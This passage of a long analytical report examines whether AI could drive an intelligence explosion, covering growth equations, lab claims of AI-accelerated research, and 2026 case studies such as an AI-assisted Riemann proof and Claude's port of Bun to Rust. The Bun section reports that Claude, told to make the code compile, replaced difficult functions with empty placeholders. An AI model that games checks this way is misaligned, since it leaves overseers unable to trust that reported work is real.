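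Training also can't be divided among unlimited numbers of chips. Each update to the parameters starts from the result of the last, and the chips must exchange data during every update. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that the resulting delays would begin to waste much of the hardware in a three-month run above about 10^28 FLOP, and would make a run above about 10^31 FLOP infeasible. By Sharma's figures, a frontier run takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Fourfold yearly growth would reach the first threshold in two and a half years and the second in seven and a half, although different model shapes or larger batches of text per update could raise both thresholds.

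These limits would slow growth but might not stop it. If spending levelled off, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year at their present rates of improvement. But algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas.

### Learning from attempts instead of text

Developers can also create new training data. A model attempts a mathematics problem thousands of times, a program checks the answers, and developers use the successful attempts in the next round of training. The supply of such problems is practically unlimited. Genewein and colleagues think that data from models practicing in simulations and in the real world may overcome the shortage of good text relatively smoothly.

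The computing used for reinforcement learning has grown so fast partly because it started small. If it starts at 1% of the computing used for pretraining, a company can multiply it by 100 while only doubling the cost of the whole training run. Once the two stages use equal amounts, the computing for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 probably came from this one-time catch-up.

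Training a model on whether its attempts succeed provides less information per attempt. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. A verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit, even if the attempt took 100,000 tokens. The problem is worse for longer tasks, because a model that works for a week before anyone can judge the result gets very few verdicts.

Letting a model think longer before it answers is another substitute for a larger training run, much as extra search was in board games. This raises the cost of every answer, but Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on companies using more computing than they can sustain. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13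 a year since 2023. Even if the cost of a given task fell only fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

The most serious doubt concerns tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as planning a business strategy. There is some evidence that progress has been uneven for this reason. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that allows only five code submissions and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning may not have focused on such settings.

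Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a large gap between how models perform on benchmarks and on ordinary work. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured in human working time, at 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the figure from Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because real projects have unclear goals and hidden constraints that benchmark designers usually remove. But a gap this large means that a rising benchmark curve can greatly overstate how much work a company could give a model.

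## Models of AI improving AI

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest new training methods. Better models could speed up that research, which could then produce still better models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) splits this loop into two parts: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it further. Writers call the process recursive self-improvement, even when people still do much of the work. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In economists' later models, whether one occurs depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next and how long a round takes.

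### The standard equation

Let A be some measure of AI's usefulness in research. Most models use the equation

rate of change of A = k × A^r

where k sets the overall pace and r describes how strongly A feeds back on its own growth. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | A becomes infinite after |
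|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 13.9 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2 years | 2 years |

When r is 1, A grows exponentially. Below 1, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Such a curve may still describe part of the growth well, until some limit that the equation leaves out slows it.

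Whether r is above or below 1 matters little at first. Ten doublings of A, which multiply it by about a thousand, take 7.5 years when r is 1.1 and 13.9 years when r is 0.9. AI could therefore improve enormously within a couple of decades even if the feedback were too weak for an explosion.

### Where r comes from

Tom Davidson and his collaborators derive r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

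rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing. L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β is positive because people find the easy ideas first, so a fixed number of researchers improves A by a smaller percentage each year.

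Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can. The amount of labour is then the available computing power C multiplied by the software's efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.1.

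Many papers instead use the letter r for λ ÷ β, which also has its threshold at 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and researchers can estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses growth rates of about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and about 2.4-fold for research staff. On a logarithmic scale those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

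| Estimate of λ ÷ β | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so we can't tell from the past record whether AI research would accelerate by itself. All five estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

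### Efficiency, capability and the current strength of the loop

Jones's equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The long-run pace of progress therefore depends on whichever of the two improves more slowly.

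Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how research time is divided between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra computing, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

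Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and found that both conditions held in 49% of cases, but warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The calculation uses the growth of the time horizon, not its level, so the large gap between benchmarks and ordinary work would not invalidate it if the gap stayed constant. If the gap is widening, the estimate for capability is too high.

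Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the loop is now. They multiply three numbers:

(return on research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency)

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is more than 1. They put the first number at 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

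Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was close to zero, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They consider even this an overestimate, so by their reckoning the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

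The 9% is an average, though, and they think the effect per point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the effect would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Their calculation is good evidence against a self-sustaining loop over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the past few months.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of how an explosion might happen. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI takes over all the research needed to keep this going. After the first doubling, the digital researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

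2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

In the table's r = 2 case, the computers would be infinitely fast after four years. This assumes that ideas never get harder to find and that only thinking takes time.

Ord's paper, from August 2026, concentrates on that last assumption. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that A can grow without bound in a finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

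- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time, however much each round adds. Solomonoff's rounds take four years in total, so A would become infinite by then even if each round added only a small constant amount.

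If every round takes at least some minimum time, infinitely many rounds take infinitely long and there is no singularity. If we add a one-month minimum to Solomonoff's example, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. Computers are 64 times as fast as at the start after four years, and about 260,000 times as fast after five. From then on, their speed multiplies by 4,096 every year.

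The minimum makes growth exponential instead of infinite, but still so steep that physical limits would soon stop it. Conventional chips may have about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency left, and the eighth doubling, after 49.5 months, would exceed that if speed and efficiency rose together. A month is also far too short for hardware, since Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. A month is more plausible for software. Ord estimates that improvements to pretraining take months and changes to the program around a model take seconds, though he expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out early if the model itself stays the same.

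Ord thinks a likely course begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth would then accelerate as AI shortened each round of research, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally plateau. He adds that AI progress could be dangerous without a singularity. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

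His result also makes an explosion hard to detect in advance. Jafari and colleagues suggest that companies could watch for one by using their own records to measure whether improvement grows more than proportionally with capability. Ord argues, about such tests in general, that no measurement over a limited range can show whether an explosion is coming, because whether A becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the curve. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in that pattern, growth would be faster than exponential but never reach a singularity.

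### Harder ideas and Thorstad's critique

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving machines will speed up their own progress until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that its best-known defenders, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, have not supplied it.

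One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and his collaborators calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and that physical resources eventually run out. He adds that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

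Those who take an explosion seriously can accept that ideas get harder to find, because their equations already include this as β. The number of human researchers could grow only slowly, while the number of digital ones would double whenever the software became twice as efficient. In these equations, an explosion depends on whether λ exceeds β, and the estimates fall on both sides. The argument from linear gains is weaker, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them.

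Thorstad's case is strongest against acceleration that continues through many orders of magnitude, because every obstacle he lists becomes more serious the longer growth goes on. It applies much less to a burst that lasts two or three years and then stops. Such a burst would not meet his definition of a singularity, but it could still take AI from roughly human level to well beyond it.

### Experiments need chips

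According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI, argued in a November 2026 interview that even unlimited ideas are of little use to a laboratory that can't test them. He rejects the simple calculation that automating 90% of researchers' work would make progress ten times faster and automating 99% would make it a hundred times faster. He says OpenAI was short of chips, not researchers, as early as 2024.

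McGrew estimates that laboratories make about 35% of the discoveries their chips would allow, and that full automation could raise this to 90%. He compares this 2.6-fold increase to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would add only 10% more discoveries. He therefore expects one large jump followed by a new shortage of hardware.

His figures are an experienced manager's guess, but the reasoning is sound if the best possible use of a chip stays the same. Better algorithms can change that. If they cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality to a third, the same chips can run three times as many experiments on models of that quality. Also, if AI companies used their chips to make discoveries 2.6 times as fast from then on, they would make 2.6 years of progress every year, which is more than a single jump but less than an explosion.

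But small experiments may be a poor substitute for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, an automated laboratory would need more computing both to find them and to benefit from them. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can replace extra chips, with inconclusive results. Tadepalli's 49% does not account for this problem, because the model behind it counts only the computing that runs the digital researchers, not the computing for their experiments.

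AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free. Training then costs half as much, and any further savings must come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress speeds up until it is limited by a part that AI can't yet improve. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check.

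The supply of chips can also grow. Better models earn more money, which pays for more computing, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This second loop could relieve the shortage, but only as fast as manufacturing and construction allow.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop in the way epidemiologists describe a disease, by asking whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size:

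reproduction number = gain × share that survives ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a better AI could raise research productivity. Only a share of that gain gets through testing, training and deployment to the next model. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number that combines these three quantities is above 1, improvements build on each other from round to round, and if it is below 1, their effects fade.

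More money or staff can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI is driving it. The length of a round also limits how fast the loop can run. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and rounds of six months, a small lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers are at work.

Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each improvement in one leads to an average of 0.4 improvements in the other. The combined number is 1.1, so the two can accelerate together although neither could alone. A regulator who assessed each company separately would miss this.

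Burtsev runs the model with different strengths of feedback, using thresholds chosen for illustration. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years after that. With the strongest feedback, AGI takes 4.5 years and superintelligence follows in less than six months. Burtsev presents these results as demonstrations, not forecasts. No data yet determine the gain or the hardening.

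The last part of the model adds a limit on physical capacity. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and that available computing grows by about 28% a year. If the world has eight times the computing that AGI needs when AGI arrives, it still has to multiply its capacity by 12.5, which takes ten years at that rate. The time needed to construct buildings and power lines would therefore delay a transition that software could otherwise make in six months.

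That result depends heavily on the assumed 28% annual growth in capacity. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has recently, the wait would be about two years. The factor of 100 is also a guess, and better algorithms could reduce it. Limited hardware can turn a sudden transition into a slow one, but the transition would probably be faster than Burtsev's figures imply.

### What laboratories report

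Anthropic has published the most about how much AI now contributes to AI research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the company said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports that the share later passed 90% and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

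METR then spent 11 weeks examining whether all this had made Anthropic's models improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that the models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

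Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic publicly estimated in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

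In Anthropic's figures, code per engineer rose more than 45-fold while the models improved perhaps twice as fast as before, so the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. If writing code took 30% of research time, making it instantaneous would make research only 1.4 times as fast. Epoch AI also tested whether AI can automate AI research yet and found early evidence that it can't (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

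By contrast, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

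The two companies may really differ, since they use different models and measure progress in different ways. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than the October analysis because it came without comparable measurements. Together with METR's report, it makes some acceleration in 2026 likely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The estimates of λ and β do not settle whether the acceleration will compound.

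### What researchers and forecasters expect

The largest survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.

Some respondents also rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. About 9% of those who answered chose "quite likely", 20% "likely", 24% "about even", and the remaining 47% "unlikely" or "quite unlikely".

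AI Impacts' 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, included a more direct question about superintelligence. Respondents gave a median probability of 60% that, if machines reach the level described above, they will be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years. Many researchers therefore expected machines to far surpass people, but not suddenly.

Newer surveys use different definitions, so their dates aren't directly comparable. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median dates, assuming it happens this century, of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Burtsev cites a wave of the survey in which 205 experts gave the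 same median and put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

In August 2025 METR published forecasts of whether effective compute would start to grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups answered before the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

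## What AI systems have done in real work

Finished work is more direct evidence of what AI can do than benchmarks or forecasts. In 2026, AI systems finished several projects that experts had expected to take years or decades. People contributed to every one of them, so it matters how much of each result came from the AI.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The hypothesis implies the tightest possible bounds on the number of primes below a given number.

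On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the Millennium problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. He had found it with the company's model Claude. Few people had expected one so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve one of the remaining problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof.

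Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics.
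- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier one that looks similar.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted every step.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. By contrast, Harald Helfgott announced a proof of a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture in 2013. The proof grew to more than 500 pages, and a computer confirmed it only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

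Understanding the proof will take much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, and it still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic's staff and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It passed the same kinds of checks, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

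### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is the theta lift, a step the proof applies many times in a row. For a calculation about the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or a million if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

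Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, argues that current AI could not have found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points to months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Some direct evidence supports this. Anthropic reports that when its staff asked Claude in August to prove the hypothesis, Claude failed, although it did find a lesser new result.

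Marcus also concludes that AGI has not arrived, since an AGI would not have needed the help. That doesn't follow if AGI means a system about as capable as a median human, because a median human could not have proved the theorem even with Alpöge's guidance. The need for guidance shows only that Claude was worse than a leading number theorist at choosing where to look.

Other results needed much less steering. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta's comparison with the results OpenAI released in October. Quanta counted 377 results, most from a single prompt, while Williams counts 706. So a model can sometimes do research-level mathematics with almost no help, but the hardest problem so far required people working closely with a model.

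The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few if any people know all of it well enough to use it. This is reasonable evidence that Claude had broader knowledge than any one person, and the theta lifts are a hint that it also had ideas an expert would not have had. We can't use the result to calculate how much faster Claude is than people, because no human has finished the same task.

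The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem allows a better comparison, at least between successive AI systems. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had translated the proof into Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens, which averages 6,300 a second, or about as much as 1,300 people talking without a break. By 9 November the company could do the same job in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast. The agents followed Wiles's proof, so this shows how quickly AI can work out the details of a known argument, not how quickly it can find a new one.

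### Searching for curves and enzymes

Some discoveries consist mostly of finding a rare object among a huge number of candidates. Elliptic curves of high rank, for example, are extremely rare. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. One solution whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions can often generate infinitely many others. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all solutions of this kind, apart from a finite set.

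Until 2026, the highest known rank of an elliptic curve was at least 29. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, and that the last human advance had taken 18 years. *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (Bischoff) says that Claude beat the record in days. Mathematicians soon retook the record. By 17 October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had a curve of rank at least 32, according to theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians.

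Nobody had searched full-time for 18 years, and computers had improved greatly in the meantime, so "days instead of 18 years" does not mean that AI made the search more than a thousand times faster. Quanta Magazine also reports, in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), that the record searches all relied on a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI sped up the search but did not supply a new method. The new curves also leave open the deeper question of whether ranks have any limit.

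Anthropic's search for new enzymes was larger. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly as many as a full-time employee works in ten years.

The agents' share of the credit for the discovery is disputed. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude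 on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

If someone told the agents roughly where to look, the 20,000 hours measure how fast they can scan a database but are little evidence of whether they can choose a promising question. The function of the enzymes was also still unknown in early October. Researchers can use a database to find an unusual stretch of DNA, but they need laboratory work to learn what it does.

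### The port of Bun

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026 under Sumner's supervision.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and two others searched it for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. A fourth copy fixed the mistakes they found.

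The AI system that rewrote Bun in Rust produced up to 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into getting Bun's existing tests to pass on six platforms.

Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days. Early on, copies of Claude disrupted one another's work with careless commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions each time instead of repairing the code by hand. The finished version passed every test and fixed 128 old bugs. It also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

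### How much faster was it?

The speed-up in calendar time is

speed-up = time people would have needed ÷ time the AI project took

Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The ratio of 365 days to 11 days is about 33.

Both numbers are open to question. A larger team might have finished in six months, but big software projects often overrun, so two years is also plausible. The 11 days count only the time until the tests passed, when the team did not yet trust the new version enough to release it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began using it 34 days later, and the general release was still in testing on 8 July, 66 days after the start. In the meantime, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings.

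| Time people would have needed | Speed-up until the tests passed (11 days) | Until first use in Claude Code (45 days) | If general release had come on day 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 year | 33 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 years | 66 | 16 | 11 |

The last two columns slightly understate the speedup, since a version written by people would also have needed checking before release. Adding the same 34 days of checking to the year of human work raises the middle figure from 8 to 9. A fair summary is that AI made the whole project roughly ten times faster, and writing and debugging the code perhaps 30 times faster.

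Very little of this speed came from each copy of Claude working faster than an engineer. Sixty-four copies running day and night for 11 days worked about 17,000 hours. Sumner's baseline of three engineers working for a year is about 6,000 hours, so an hour of one copy's time accomplished only about as much as 20 minutes of an engineer's. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, an average of 11 a second each, which is a fraction of the speed a frontier model can reach. They presumably spent much of their time reading code and waiting for tests, and many were only checking the others' work. The project was fast because the work could be split among many copies that ran without stopping, so it is better evidence for collective superintelligence than for speed superintelligence.

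The port saved proportionally less money than time. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Assuming, for illustration, that an engineer costs $200,000 a year, three engineers would have cost $600,000, or about 3.6 times as much. But Sumner says the team would never have stopped other work for a year to do the port by hand. Bun's realistic alternative was to keep the old code and continue fixing its bugs.

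### Freelance projects and research reports

Most paid work doesn't come with extensive automatic checks. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

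A rise from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months is very fast. But a client who gave every project to the best model would still get work below a professional's standard more than half the time. The index measures only whether a model matches the professional, so even a score of 100% would not show that the model was better.

Epoch AI set a harder test using tasks from its own work, and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the six recent models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

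The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would do limited damage in a project like Bun's, where tests catch bad decisions whatever the reviewer thinks, but a research report may have no check other than the reviewer's judgement.

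AI systems show a similar weakness in forecasting. Being able to prove a theorem evidently doesn't make them good at judging how soon someone will prove it. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would appear within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

### Checkable answers and unpublished failures

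The clearest successes had answers that a computer could check. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, Bun's tests pass or fail, and Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points on the record curve that anyone can verify by putting them into the equation. Failed attempts used only computing time, which the companies could afford, so the agents could make thousands of them. The enzyme search fits this pattern only partly because, although the scanning was cheap, finding out what the enzymes do is expensive.

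People disagree about how far such success will spread. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Bun port supports Yudkowsky's view for tasks with reliable tests. But AI research also involves choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, and Epoch's study found models weak at such judgements.

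Published successes are also a selected sample. Sumner set aside a week to see whether the port could work, and did not expect it to. An engineer whose trial week ended in failure would have had little reason to write about it. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a success rate from its October results without knowing how many problems its models tried. The rate would be about 38% if the 377 results came from 1,000 problems, but below 0.4% if they came from 100,000.

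This selection matters less for claims about what is possible, because one checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to show that a person and an AI can find one. It matters a great deal for estimating how often AI would succeed at the next task, and tests that fix their tasks in advance are a better guide to that. On those tests, the best models currently match professionals on 41% of freelance projects and match Epoch's staff on none of their tasks.

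## How fast an AI could act in the physical world

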